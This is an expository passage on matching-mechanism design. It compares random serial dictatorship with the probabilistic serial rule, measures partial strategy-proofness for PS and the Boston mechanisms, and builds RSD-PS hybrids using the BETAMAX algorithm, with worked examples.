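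The standard four-agent example can be enlarged in both ways. Suppose first that there are k copies of each object and 2k agents with each ranking. The first 2k agents in the order take all the copies of a and b. If exactly half of them prefer a, they all get their favourite. If more than half do, the surplus agents have to take b. So an agent who prefers a gets b only when the order happens to put too many such agents among the first 2k, and this imbalance becomes smaller relative to the market as k grows.

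| Copies of each object | Chance that an agent who prefers a gets b |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

For large k, the expected surplus grows in proportion to the square root of k, while the number of agents grows in proportion to k. The chance of getting the wrong object therefore tends to zero, which is its value under PS.

Suppose instead that the market consists of 1,000 separate groups of four agents, each with its own four objects. Everyone ranks their own group's objects above all others, and within each group the rankings match the standard example. There are 4,000 agents and 4,000 different objects, but each agent still competes with only three others. The chance of getting b instead of a remains 1/12, however many groups there are.

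Che and Kojima's result also concerns the size of the difference between RSD and PS, while Manea's concerns whether any improvement exists. In the example with many copies, an agent who prefers a always keeps a small chance of b, and an agent who prefers b keeps a small chance of a. They could gain by trading these chances, so RSD is not ordinally efficient for any finite k, although the gain becomes negligible as k grows. Manea's theorem implies that almost every profile with many object types allows some improvement, but not that the improvement is large.

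Waste also persists as the number of object types grows. Basteck and Ehlers note that copying their example many times makes total waste grow without limit. With 1,000 separate groups like the one in the object-waste example, RSD leaves, on average, 250 objects unused and 250 people who would have accepted them with nothing.

A designer therefore needs to know how many copies of each object there are, as well as how many people take part. A school district with a few schools and hundreds of places at each loses little efficiency by using RSD, although people also have less reason to lie under PS in such markets. A housing authority whose flats all differ can't assume that the loss will be small, even if it has thousands of flats.

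## Measuring how much strategy-proofness a mechanism gives up

A designer who finds RSD too wasteful has to accept a mechanism under which agents can sometimes gain by reporting a false ranking. These mechanisms range from those where only a few agents gain by lying, in particular circumstances, to those where almost every agent should lie. Mennle and Seuken proposed partial strategy-proofness, which uses a number between 0 and 1 to distinguish them.

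### A lie that pays only some agents

They start with PS and three agents. Agent 1 ranks the objects a > b > c, agent 2 ranks them b > a > c, and agent 3 ranks them b > c > a.

If everyone is honest, agents 2 and 3 finish b at time 1/2. Agent 2 then joins agent 1 on a, which runs out at time 3/4, and all three eat c until time 1. If agent 1 instead claims to prefer b to a, all three eat b until time 1/3. Agents 1 and 2 then eat a until time 5/6, and all three eat c until time 1.

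| Agent 1's report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (true) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b, a, c (false) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Lying lowers agent 1's chance of getting a by 1/4 and raises its chance of getting b by 1/3. If agent 1 places no value on c, lying benefits it exactly when it values b at more than 3/4 of its value for a. For example, if it values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, lying raises its expected utility from 7.5 to 8, but if it values b at only 5, lying lowers its expected utility from 7.5 to about 6.7.

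### The degree of strategy-proofness

Mennle and Seuken turned this threshold into a restriction on utility functions. First subtract the value of the agent's last choice from all its values, so that the last choice is worth zero. For a number $r$ between 0 and 1, the restriction requires that

$$u(y) \le r\,u(x) \quad\text{whenever the agent prefers } x \text{ to } y.$$

With r = 1/2 and four objects, values of 100, 50, 25 and 0 just satisfy the restriction. Values of 100, 60, 10 and 0 violate it, because the first two are too close together.

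A mechanism is *r-partially strategy-proof* if truth-telling maximises expected utility for every agent whose utility function satisfies the restriction at r, whatever the others report. The *degree of strategy-proofness* is the largest r for which this holds. A degree of 1 means full strategy-proofness, because every utility function satisfies the restriction at r = 1. The same mechanism can have different degrees in markets with different numbers of agents or objects.

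### Why two axioms guarantee a positive degree

Mennle and Seuken proved that the degree is positive exactly when the mechanism satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance, two of the three axioms that are together equivalent to strategy-proofness. The proof uses a condition on all lies, called here the *first-loss condition*. If a lie changes the agent's lottery, then among the objects whose probabilities change, the one the agent truly ranks highest must become less likely.

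**The axioms imply the first-loss condition.** We can turn the false ranking back into the true one by moving the agent's true favourite up to first place, one swap at a time, then the true second choice up to second place, and so on. By swap monotonicity, each swap that moves the favourite up either leaves the lottery unchanged or makes the favourite more likely. All later swaps take place below the favourite, so by upper invariance they do not affect its probability. If the lottery changes while the favourite moves up, the favourite is therefore more likely under the true ranking than under the false one. If it does not, the same argument applies to the second choice, and so on down the ranking.

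**The first-loss condition implies a positive degree.** Because there are finitely many preference profiles, there is a smallest nonzero amount δ by which a change of report alters one of the agent's probabilities. Suppose x is the first object that a lie affects, and y is the object just below x in the true ranking. By the first-loss condition, the agent loses at least δu(x). It gains a total probability of at most 1 of objects worth at most u(y). Its net gain is therefore at most u(y) − δu(x), which is not positive if u(y) ≤ δu(x), so the degree is at least δ. This bound is crude. In the three-agent example, agent 1's chance of c changes by 1/12, so δ is at most 1/12, but the degree is 3/4.

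**A positive degree implies the axioms.** If a lie raised the probability of the highest-ranked object it affects, it would benefit an agent who values all lower-ranked objects at almost nothing. For every r above zero, some such agent satisfies the restriction, so a positive degree requires the first-loss condition.

When two reports differ only in the order of two neighbouring objects, a and b, either could be the true one, so the first-loss condition applies to a switch in either direction. If switching changes any probabilities, the first affected object cannot be the same in both rankings, because its probability would have to fall in both directions. It must therefore be a in the ranking with a above b, and b in the other. So objects ranked above the pair keep their probabilities, and moving b above a, if it changes anything, makes b more likely and a less likely.

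PS satisfies both axioms, so its degree is positive in every market. Naive Boston, described below, can violate swap monotonicity, and when it does, its degree is zero.

### What follows from the degree alone

An official who knows only that a mechanism is 1/2-partially strategy-proof cannot promise that honesty is best for an agent who values a at 1, b at 0.6 and c at 0. Suppose the mechanism gives this agent a 1/3 chance of each object if the agent ranks a above b, but gives a, b and c with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 if the agent reports b, a, c. The lie lowers the agent's chance of a by 1/6 and raises the chance of b by 1/3. Since c is worth 0, the agent benefits from lying whenever b is worth more than half as much as a.

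Mennle and Seuken generalised this construction to any r strictly between 0 and 1 and any utility function that violates the restriction, as long as there are at least three objects. The organiser can make the mechanism anonymous by drawing at random which agent plays the special role. The restriction therefore describes the largest group of agents to whom an official who knows only r can promise that truthful reporting is optimal.

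A particular mechanism may protect more agents than its degree implies. With five agents and five objects, the degree of PS is 1/2. An agent with values of 7.99, 4, 2, 1 and 0 violates the restriction, since 4 is slightly more than half of 7.99. Yet an exhaustive computer search found no situation in which this agent gains by lying. With three or four agents and the same number of objects, however, every agent who violates the restriction at the degree of PS can gain by lying in some situation.

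### Computing the degree

The definition covers infinitely many utility functions, so a computer cannot check it directly. Mennle and Seuken found an equivalent test with finitely many inequalities. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the agent's chances of its true $k$-th choice when it tells the truth and when it lies. A mechanism is r-partially strategy-proof exactly when, for every profile, every lie and every $K$,

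$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} r^k p_k \;\ge\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} r^k q_k .$$

At r = 1 this is stochastic dominance. A smaller r discounts less preferred objects more heavily.

To see why the test works, write the value of the $k$-th choice as $u_k = r^k w_k$. The restriction then means that $w_k$ never rises from one choice to the next, and $w_n = 0$ because the last choice is worth nothing. If $D_K$ is the left side of the inequality minus the right side, the expected utility lost by lying is

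$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (p_k-q_k)\,u_k \;=\; \sum_{K=1}^{n-1}(w_K-w_{K+1})\,D_K .$$

If no $D_K$ is negative, agents never gain by lying, but if some $D_K$ is negative, an agent for whom $w$ falls steeply just after the $K$-th choice gains by lying. In the three-agent example, the inequality for K = 2 is (3/4)r ≥ (1/2)r + (1/3)r², which holds exactly when r is at most 3/4.

The test gives exact degrees, but the number of profiles grows very fast, and sixteen agents with four objects already have more than 10²². One shortcut is to check only lies that swap two neighbouring objects in an agent's ranking, which is enough for full strategy-proofness. *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness* (Mennle and Seuken, 2015) shows that the shortcut gives a weaker guarantee for partial strategy-proofness. If no such swap benefits agents who satisfy the restriction at r, the mechanism is guaranteed to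 be only r²-partially strategy-proof, and no exponent below 2 works in general. For example, checking only swaps at r = 1/2 guarantees only 1/4-partial strategy-proofness.

### Degrees of known mechanisms

The two Boston mechanisms assign objects in rounds, and a random order of the agents decides who gets an object when too many apply. Under naive Boston, agents without an object apply to their second choice in round two, their third choice in round three and so on, even if that object is already taken. Under adaptive Boston, they apply to their favorite remaining object in each round.

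| Mechanism | 3 agents, 3 objects | 4 agents, 4 objects |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | 1 | 1 |
| PS | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Adaptive Boston | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Naive Boston | 1/2 | 0 |

PS's degree of strategy-proofness falls to 1/2 with four agents because of profiles like the following. Agent 1 ranks a, b, c, d; agent 2 ranks b, c, d, a; agent 3 ranks c, a, b, d; and agent 4 ranks c, b, d, a. If agent 1 reports truthfully, it gets a with probability 3/4 and d with probability 1/4. If it ranks b first instead, it gets a or b with probability 1/2 each, which is better for it if b is worth more than half as much as a.

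Suppose three agents all rank a over b over c under the adaptive Boston mechanism. If they all report truthfully, each has a 1/3 chance of every object. An agent who instead ranks b first is the only one to apply for it in round one, and so is certain to get it. If c is worth nothing, the agent gains from this lie when b is worth more than half as much as a. With four agents and four objects, the last worth nothing, the agent is better off lying when three times the value of b exceeds the combined value of a and c. If c is worth almost nothing, b needs to be worth only slightly more than a third as much as a.

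**Naive Boston.** With three agents and three objects, the two Boston mechanisms coincide, because an agent whose second choice is already taken is the only one left and gets the last object under either mechanism. With four of each, an agent can waste a round applying for a taken object while others are still competing. Suppose agent 1's true ranking is a, c, b, d, agents 2 and 3 rank a first and b second, and agent 4 ranks c first. If agent 1 doesn't get a, it applies in round two for c, which agent 4 already has, while agent 2 or 3 takes b.

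| Agent 1's report under naive Boston | a | c | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b, d (true) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| a, b, c, d (false) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The lie gives agent 1 a lottery that stochastically dominates the truthful one, so agent 1 gains from lying whatever its utilities are. Mennle and Seuken proved that the degree is zero whenever there are at least four agents and four objects and no spare capacity. Under adaptive Boston, agent 1 would skip c and compete for b in round two without having to lie.

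### What happens as copies multiply

The degree of PS rises when there are more copies of each object. Suppose the three-agent example has k copies of each object and k agents with each ranking, and one agent who ranks a, b, c falsely reports b, a, c. Honesty still gives it (3/4, 0, 1/4), while the lie gives it

$$\left(\frac{k+2}{4k+2},\ \frac{k}{2k+1},\ \frac{k}{4k+2}\right).$$

With c worth nothing, the lie pays only if b is worth more than $1 - \frac{1}{4k}$ of a.

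| Copies of each object | Lying pays if b is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% of a |
| 10 | 97.5% of a |
| 100 | 99.75% of a |

An agent that lies under PS spends time eating something it likes less. It can make up for this only by changing when objects run out, and one agent among many has little influence on that. In this example, the lie keeps object a available for an extra 1/12 of a unit of time when k = 1, but only 1/804 when k = 100.

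Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, proved the general result that, for a fixed set of object types and an agent with a given utility function, truth-telling is optimal under PS once there are enough copies of each type, however many other agents there are and whatever they report. The number of copies needed may depend on the utility function. Daniel Abächerli proved in 2017 that the degree of strategy-proofness of PS tends to 1 as the market grows, so for any r below 1, a single market size is large enough to make truth-telling optimal for all agents who satisfy the restriction at r.

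Adaptive Boston does not improve in this way. Mennle and Seuken computed a degree of 1/2 for three object types with 3, 6 and 9 agents, and 1/3 for four types with 4 and 8 agents. The degree cannot rise above these values, however many copies there are. When all agents have the same ranking, with a first, an agent who instead reports b first gets b for certain, while a truthful report gives it an equal chance of every object type.

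### Rival measures and the advice they support

The table compares what an official who knows only that the mechanism passes a given test can honestly tell participants about how to fill in the form.

| Measure | What it guarantees | Honest advice to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Weak strategy-proofness | Each lie that changes the lottery fails to pay under some utility function | No lie is sure to help you regardless of your values |
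| Convex strategy-proofness | For each ranking, there is a utility function under which no lie ever pays | Some people with your ranking should be honest, but you may not be one of them |
| r-partial strategy-proofness | No lie pays agents who satisfy the restriction at r | Be honest if each object is worth at most r times the next better one to you |
| ε-approximate strategy-proofness | No lie gains more than ε when values run from 0 to 1 | You may gain by lying, but never more than ε |
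| Strategy-proofness in the large | Gains from lying vanish as the market grows | You have little to gain by lying if the market is big enough |
| Share of manipulable profiles | How often someone can gain by lying | None, because the share does not identify who can gain |

Balbuzanov's *Convex strategyproofness with an application to the probabilistic serial mechanism* introduced the second measure, convex strategy-proofness, and proved that PS satisfies it. Any positive degree of strategy-proofness implies both convex and weak strategy-proofness, but convex strategy-proofness does not imply a positive degree. Suppose an agent gets a, b and c with probabilities (0, 1/2, 1/2) if it ranks b above c, and (1/4, 0, 3/4) if it ranks c above b. If its true ranking is a, b, c and it values c at zero, it gains by lying when it values a more than twice as much as b. Mennle and Seuken showed that this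 mechanism is convex strategy-proof. But the agents who gain by lying are those who most strongly prefer their first choice, the opposite of what happens under PS.

Approximate strategy-proofness covers every agent, including those who are nearly indifferent between two objects. A degree close to 1 implies a small ε. With m objects, Mennle and Seuken's bound on the gain is

$$\varepsilon \le \sum_{k=1}^{m} (1-r^k).$$

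For three objects, this is about 0.06 at r = 0.99, but at r = 3/4 it exceeds 1 and so gives no information.

A mechanism can also be very bad even if its ε is small. Suppose each agent gets some fixed object with probability (n − 1)/n and the object it ranks last with probability 1/n. Every agent should then rank its favourite object last, although with 100 agents none gains more than 0.01 by doing so. This mechanism is strategy-proof in the large, but its degree of strategy-proofness is zero.

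Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed that test in *Strategyproofness in the Large*. They argue that a designer loses almost nothing in a large market by considering only mechanisms that pass it, but can lose a lot by insisting on full strategy-proofness. They start from any mechanism where agents play an equilibrium, possibly by lying. They then construct a new mechanism that collects honest reports, computes their distribution, and plays the equilibrium strategy for that distribution on each agent's behalf. In a large market, one agent's report hardly changes the distribution, so an agent gains little by misreporting. McLennan, Takayama and Tamura (2025) use this standard in *Efficient Computationally Tractable School Choice Mechanisms* to defend school choice mechanisms based on PS.

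If a mechanism's degree of strategy-proofness tends to 1 as the number of copies of each object grows, the mechanism is strategy-proof in the large. But this property describes a growing sequence of markets, so an official cannot use it to determine whether a market with 40 flats is large enough.

Another approach, *ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility*, lets agents be uncertain about the others' reports. The lottery an agent gets from telling the truth, averaged over its beliefs about those reports, must stochastically dominate the lottery from any lie. The incentive to be honest therefore depends on agents' beliefs, which the designer may get wrong. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* (2020) proves that if the property must also hold under small changes in those beliefs, no mechanism for four or more agents can satisfy it while being ordinally efficient and treating equals equally.

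Counting manipulable profiles can make a mechanism look worse than it is. In experiments published in 2018, Hosseini and colleagues found that someone could almost always gain by lying under PS, but they did not measure how much they could gain. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez developed a related method, which ranks one mechanism as more manipulable than another if agents can gain by lying in every situation where they could under the other, and in some where they could not. This ranking never contradicts a ranking by degree, but it leaves many pairs unranked. With random priorities, it cannot distinguish between the two Boston mechanisms, although their degrees differ clearly.

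### The size, likelihood and difficulty of a successful lie

The degree depends on whether any agent who satisfies the restriction can gain by misreporting at any profile. A tiny gain at one rare profile lowers the degree as much as a large gain at a common one.

Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, proved that when there are at least as many agents as objects, no lie under PS raises an agent's expected utility above 1.5 times its truthful level. The worst case arises when the agent values some objects (the good ones) at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. Its truthful expected utility is then roughly the time T at which the last good object runs out. If T is at least 2/3, the bound is immediate, because no agent can get more than one unit in total. For smaller T, the proof uses the fact that no lie can make the good objects last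 longer than they would if the agent were absent.

In the four-agent example above, an agent who values a and b at almost 1 and the other objects at almost 0 raises its expected utility by a third, from 3/4 to 1. Such cases are unusual. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the average gain was small even with few agents and objects.

These figures assume that the agent knows everyone else's report, but a lie based on a wrong guess can leave the agent worse off. In the three-agent example, the agent who values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0 gains 0.5 by ranking b first. If both other agents instead rank a, c, b, honesty gives it a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, worth 9.33, while the lie gives it b for certain, worth 9. If the agent is sure that one of these two profiles is the true one, it should lie only if it thinks the first has a probability above 40%.

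Even an agent with full information may struggle to find a lie that helps. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues proved in *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* that finding a report that raises expected utility under PS is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large market. This offers little protection in small markets, where an agent can try every false ranking.

The degree also does not measure how many people satisfy the restriction. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, and their values for the objects in between are independent and uniformly distributed. With three objects, PS has a degree of 3/4, and truth-telling is guaranteed to be optimal for three quarters of people. With four objects, its degree is 1/2, but the guarantee covers only one person in eight, because the gaps between a person's values must all be large enough.

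Mennle and Seuken leave open what degree of strategy-proofness is high enough and doubt that one answer fits every market. They suggest using surveys, or systems in which people bid points, to estimate how strongly participants prefer some objects to others. They also suggest laboratory experiments to test if the degree affects whether people lie about their preferences.

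## Building a hybrid of random serial dictatorship and probabilistic serial

With four agents and four objects, RSD has a degree of strategy-proofness of 1 and PS has a degree of 1/2. A designer who finds 1/2 too low but wants some of PS's efficiency can let a biased coin choose between the two mechanisms. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2013) shows when such a mixture is a real compromise and how large the share of PS can be.

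For two mechanisms φ and ψ and a number β between 0 and 1, the *β-hybrid* is

$$h^{\beta} = (1-\beta)\,\varphi + \beta\,\psi .$$

At every preference profile, each entry in the hybrid's table is the weighted average of the corresponding entries in the tables of φ and ψ. The number β is the *mixing factor*. A hybrid of RSD and PS with β = 0.3 uses RSD with probability 0.7 and PS with probability 0.3. The hybrid treats equals equally because both RSD and PS do.

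The organiser has to collect the rankings before tossing the coin. If agents knew that the coin had selected PS before submitting their rankings, they would have the same reasons to lie as under PS alone. The hybrid improves their incentives only because each agent has to submit one ranking for both mechanisms.

### Three conditions for a real trade-off

It seems obvious that a hybrid with 1% of ψ should be almost as strategy-proof as φ. But for some pairs of mechanisms, even the smallest share of ψ reduces the degree of strategy-proofness to zero. Mennle and Seuken found three conditions that together prevent this:

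- **Strategy-proofness**: φ is strategy-proof.
- **Upper invariance**: under ψ, agents cannot change their chances of better objects by reordering worse ones.
- **Weakly less varying**: if swapping two neighbouring objects leaves an agent's lottery unchanged under φ, it also leaves it unchanged under ψ.

They proved that if a pair meets these conditions, then for every r below 1, some positive β makes the hybrid r-partially strategy-proof. So a designer willing to give up even a little strategy-proofness can always include some share of ψ.

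They also proved that raising β never raises the degree. An agent never gains by lying under φ, so a lie that benefits the agent under the hybrid must also do so under ψ. Raising β gives ψ more weight, which increases the gain from that lie.

### Why some positive share is always possible

The proof compares how much an agent loses by lying under φ with the most it could gain by lying under ψ. Let the agent's true ranking be $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$, with values $u_1 > u_2 > \dots > u_n = 0$. Like δ in the previous section, let ε be the smallest nonzero change that any change of report makes to one of the agent's probabilities under φ.

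**The cost under φ.** Suppose the lie changes the agent's lottery under φ, and let $a_L$ be the highest-ranked object whose probability changes. Since φ is strategy-proof, the lie cannot raise the agent's chance of getting one of its top L objects. The chances of the first L − 1 stay the same, so the chance of $a_L$ must fall, by at least ε. The lie does not raise the chance of getting one of the top k objects for any other k either. By the expected utility formula from the first section, the agent therefore loses at least

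$$\varepsilon\,(u_L - u_{L+1}).$$

**The gain under ψ.** As in the proof of the first-loss condition, we turn the false ranking back into the true one by swapping $a_1$ up to first place, then $a_2$ up to second place, and so on. Under φ, if one of these swaps changes the lottery, the object moved up becomes more likely, and later swaps don't undo the increase. The objects above $a_L$ have the same probabilities under both rankings, so the swaps that raise them don't change the lottery.

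Because ψ is weakly less varying, these swaps do not change the lottery under ψ either. The remaining swaps involve objects ranked below $a_{L-1}$, so by upper invariance they do not change the agent's chances of getting $a_1$ through $a_{L-1}$. At best, the agent lies and gets $a_L$ for sure instead of their last choice for sure, so they gain at most $u_L$.

**The comparison.** An agent who satisfies the restriction at r has $u_{L+1} \le r\,u_L$. Under φ, the lie therefore costs it at least $\varepsilon(1-r)u_L$. Honesty is optimal under the hybrid if

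$$(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon\,(1-r)\,u_L \;\ge\; \beta\,u_L ,$$

which holds exactly when

$$\beta \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon(1-r)}{\varepsilon(1-r)+1}.$$

The right-hand side is positive for every r below 1, and it does not depend on the profile, the lie or the agent's utility function. If the lie has no effect under φ, then by the argument about swaps it has no effect under ψ either, so the agent gains nothing.

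The bound proves that a positive share exists, but it is too small to be useful. Under RSD, every probability is a multiple of 1/n!, and with four agents ε is exactly 1/24. At r = 0.75, the bound then allows a PS share of only 1/97, or about 1%, while the largest share that works is over 30%. With ten agents and r = 0.9, using 1/10! for ε gives a share of about one in 36 million.

### What goes wrong without each condition

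If φ is not strategy-proof, mixing may not help. Suppose ψ uses the same table whatever agents report. It is then upper invariant and weakly less varying than any other mechanism. An agent who gains by lying under φ also gains under every hybrid with β below 1, because ψ gives that agent the same lottery either way. The hybrid's degree of strategy-proofness is therefore no higher than that of φ.

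A change in student housing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows why upper invariance is needed. *Trade-offs between Strategyproofness and Efficiency of Ordinal Mechanisms* (Mennle, 2016) reports that MIT used RSD until 2002 and switched in 2003 to a mechanism that first maximises the number of students who get a room and then takes their rankings into account. In Mennle's example, Alice prefers room North to room South but would accept either, while Bob would accept only North. Under RSD, if Alice comes first, she takes North, Bob gets nothing and South stays empty. The new mechanism always gives South to Alice and North to Bob. But if Alice claims that South is unacceptable, only one of them can get a room, and she has a 50% chance of North.

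Suppose MIT had used the new mechanism with probability β and RSD otherwise. Alice would get North with probability (1 − β)/2 and South with probability (1 + β)/2 if she told the truth. If she lied, she would get North with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. If North is worth 1 to her and having no room is worth 0, she gains by lying when South is worth less than β/(1 + β). For β = 0.01, this threshold is about 1% of the value of North. The restriction on utilities never excludes people who care this little about their second choice, so the degree is zero for every positive β.

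To see why ψ must be weakly less varying, suppose agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c and the other two agents rank them c, a, b. Under RSD, agent 1 never has to choose between b and c, because if a is gone by its turn, c is gone too. Swapping b and c in its report therefore has no effect. Now suppose ψ gives agent 1 c if it ranks b above c, and b if it ranks c above b. In any hybrid of the two, lying does not change agent 1's assignment under RSD and gets it a better object under ψ, so it should lie whatever its utilities are.

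Real mechanisms can also fail these conditions. Rank value mechanisms are not upper invariant, and naive Boston is not weakly less varying than RSD. Adaptive Boston, however, meets all the conditions.

### Why RSD and PS meet the conditions

RSD is strategy-proof. PS is upper invariant because an agent that swaps two objects in its ranking starts eating either of them only after every object it ranks above them has run out. Until then, all agents eat as they would have without the swap.

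Showing that PS is weakly less varying than RSD takes more work. Suppose agent 1 swaps two neighbouring objects, x and y, in its report, and its lottery changes under PS. Let τ be the time when the last of the objects it ranks above x and y runs out. Both x and y must still be available after τ, since otherwise agent 1 would eat the same objects at the same times under either report. In particular, τ is less than 1.

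Under RSD, the swap matters if, in some order, agent 1 chooses between x and y after other agents have taken everything it prefers to both. We can build such an order from the way the agents eat under PS.

1. List all the objects that have run out by time τ. Any s of them add up to s units of probability, and no agent has eaten a full unit by then. So more than s agents have eaten from these s objects, and at least s of them are not agent 1.
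2. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result on matching, we can therefore assign each listed object to a different agent, other than agent 1, who ate some of it. (Mennle and Seuken construct this assignment directly, by induction.)
3. Let these agents choose first, in the order in which their objects ran out under PS. An agent who ate some of an object did so only after everything it liked better had run out. Those better objects come earlier in the list, so other agents have already taken them, and the agent takes its assigned object.
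4. Agent 1 chooses next. Everything it prefers to x and y has gone, but both x and y remain.

RSD uses this order with positive probability, so the swap also changes agent 1's lottery under RSD.

The reverse does not hold, because some swaps change an agent's lottery under RSD but not under PS. In the standard four-agent profile, a and b both run out at time 1/2 under PS, so agent 1 gets the same lottery if it swaps b and c. Under RSD, the swap eliminates agent 1's 1/12 chance of b, because agent 1 now takes c when it chooses second, after agent 2. The conditions allow a lie to hurt the agent under RSD without affecting it under PS.

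### What mixing does for efficiency

A hybrid of two ex-post efficient mechanisms is ex-post efficient, because the organiser can combine their two lotteries over efficient assignments. For any agent and any k, switching from RSD to a hybrid with weight β on PS changes the agent's chance of getting one of its top k objects by exactly β times as much as a full switch to PS would.

If PS dominates RSD at some profile, the hybrid dominates RSD and PS dominates the hybrid. Each agent's gain in expected utility over RSD is β times its gain from switching fully to PS, so every agent prefers a larger β. If neither RSD nor PS dominates the other, the hybrid doesn't dominate either of them, and neither of them dominates the hybrid.

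In the standard four-agent profile, PS does dominate RSD. Agent 1's lottery under the hybrid is

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5/12 + β/12 | 1/12 − β/12 | 5/12 + β/12 | 1/12 − β/12 |

With β = 0.3, its chance of a is 44.2%, compared with 41.7% under RSD and 50% under PS.

For every β below 1, agents 1 and 3 would still like to trade their remaining chances of b and a, so the hybrid is not ordinally efficient here. The same is true wherever RSD is not ordinally efficient, because the hybrid's lottery contains RSD's with weight 1 − β, and replacing that part with a better lottery would improve the whole.

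At all other profiles, the hybrid is ordinally efficient. Aziz showed that if RSD is ordinally efficient at a profile, so is every ex-post efficient random assignment, including the hybrid. A hybrid with β below 1 is therefore ordinally efficient at the same profiles as RSD. Mixing RSD with PS can reduce the efficiency losses, but removing them requires using PS alone.

### Profiles where PS does not dominate

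Agents do not always agree that PS is better. In the earlier profile, X, Y and Z rank the objects abc, bac and acb. Switching from RSD to PS lowers X's chance of c from 1/3 to 1/4 and raises Y's from 1/6 to 1/4, while Z's lottery stays the same. Compared with RSD, a hybrid moves probability β/12 of c from X to Y. Both rank c last, so X gains and Y loses.

Hosseini, Larson and Cohen (2015), in *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule*, measured how often PS dominates RSD. For each pairing of a number of agents with a number of objects, they drew 1,000 profiles at random, with every ranking equally likely. When there were equal numbers of agents and objects, the share of profiles at which PS dominated RSD fell towards zero as the market grew. They concluded that RSD may often be the more suitable mechanism when there are at least as many objects as agents.

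This finding weakens the case for a hybrid, since at most profiles in such markets any move towards PS would make some agents worse off. But RSD is still inefficient at almost every profile when there are many object types, because by Manea's theorem some other random assignment dominates it, even if the PS assignment does not. Real applicants also tend to agree about which rooms or schools are good, whereas uniformly drawn rankings show no such agreement.

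Where nobody can gain without someone else losing, a designer may still want some PS because it is envy-free. If X values a at 1 and c at 0, it envies Y under the hybrid exactly when its value for b exceeds

$$\frac{3}{4-\beta}.$$

This threshold is 0.75 under RSD, 0.83 at β = 0.4 and 1 under PS. Fewer agents therefore have reason to envy others under a hybrid than under RSD, but only pure PS guarantees that none do.

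### Finding the largest share of PS

A designer usually chooses the lowest acceptable degree of strategy-proofness, r, and then looks for the largest mixing factor that achieves it. Mennle and Seuken's BETAMAX algorithm searches for this factor using the finite test for partial strategy-proofness from the previous section.

The algorithm starts with β = 1 and goes through every agent, every profile, every lie and every K from 1 to the number of objects. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the agent's chances of its true k-th choice when it tells the truth and when it lies. For each mechanism, the algorithm computes

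$$D_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r^k\,(p_k - q_k).$$

Under RSD this sum is never negative. If it is not negative under PS either, the case places no limit on β. If it is negative under PS, the hybrid passes the test only if

$$\beta \;\le\; \frac{D_K^{\text{RSD}}}{D_K^{\text{RSD}} - D_K^{\text{PS}}}.$$

BETAMAX lowers β to this value if β is higher. Reducing β never causes the hybrid to fail a test it has already passed, so one run through all the cases gives the exact answer.

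### One constraint worked by hand

In the three-agent example from the previous section, agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. Agent 1 considers claiming to prefer b to a.

| Agent 1's lottery over a, b, c | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | (5/6, 0, 1/6) | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) |
| PS | (3/4, 0, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) |
| β-hybrid | (5/6 − β/12, 0, 1/6 + β/12) | (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) |

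Under RSD, the lie exchanges a 1/3 chance of a for a 1/3 chance of b, which never benefits the agent. Under PS, it also lowers the agent's chance of c.

Suppose c is worth nothing to agent 1 and b is worth r times as much as a. Honesty is at least as good as the lie if

$$\frac{5}{6} - \frac{\beta}{12} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r}{3},$$

or β ≤ 4(1 − r). This limit applies for r between 3/4 and 1. At r = 0.9, the hybrid may contain at most 40% of PS. At r = 3/4 the limit reaches 1, which allows pure PS and matches its degree of strategy-proofness.

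BETAMAX checks many other constraints, but with three agents none is tighter than this one. Because neither mechanism depends on the names of the agents or objects, we can fix agent 1's ranking and go through the 21 combinations of rankings for the other two. Lying helps under PS in only one other case, where agents 1 and 2 both rank the objects a, b, c and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. That case gives the same limit of 4(1 − r).

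Hosseini and colleagues used this other profile, with different object names, to argue for RSD. If everyone is honest, RSD and PS produce identical tables there, but an agent can gain by lying only under PS. Mixing in some PS at this profile therefore weakens incentives without improving anyone's lottery.

With three agents, RSD is already ordinally efficient, so the only benefit of adding PS is less envy.

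### How much PS a designer can use

In a four-agent profile from the previous section, agent 1 ranks the objects abcd, and the others rank them bcda, cabd and cbda. If agent 1 swaps a and b in its report, its lottery changes as follows.

| Agent 1's lottery over a, b, c, d | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | (5/6, 1/24, 0, 1/8) | (5/12, 11/24, 0, 1/8) |
| PS | (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) |

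The same calculation as before limits the mixing factor to

$$\beta \;\le\; \frac{5(1-r)}{2+r}.$$

The table compares this limit with the largest share possible with three agents.

| Required degree r | Largest share of PS, three agents | Limit from this lie, four agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

With four agents, other lies can be more restrictive, so the possible share may be smaller than the value in the last column. Mennle and Seuken ran BETAMAX for markets with three, four and five agents and as many objects as agents. With four agents and a required degree of 0.75, the hybrid can contain more than 30% of PS.

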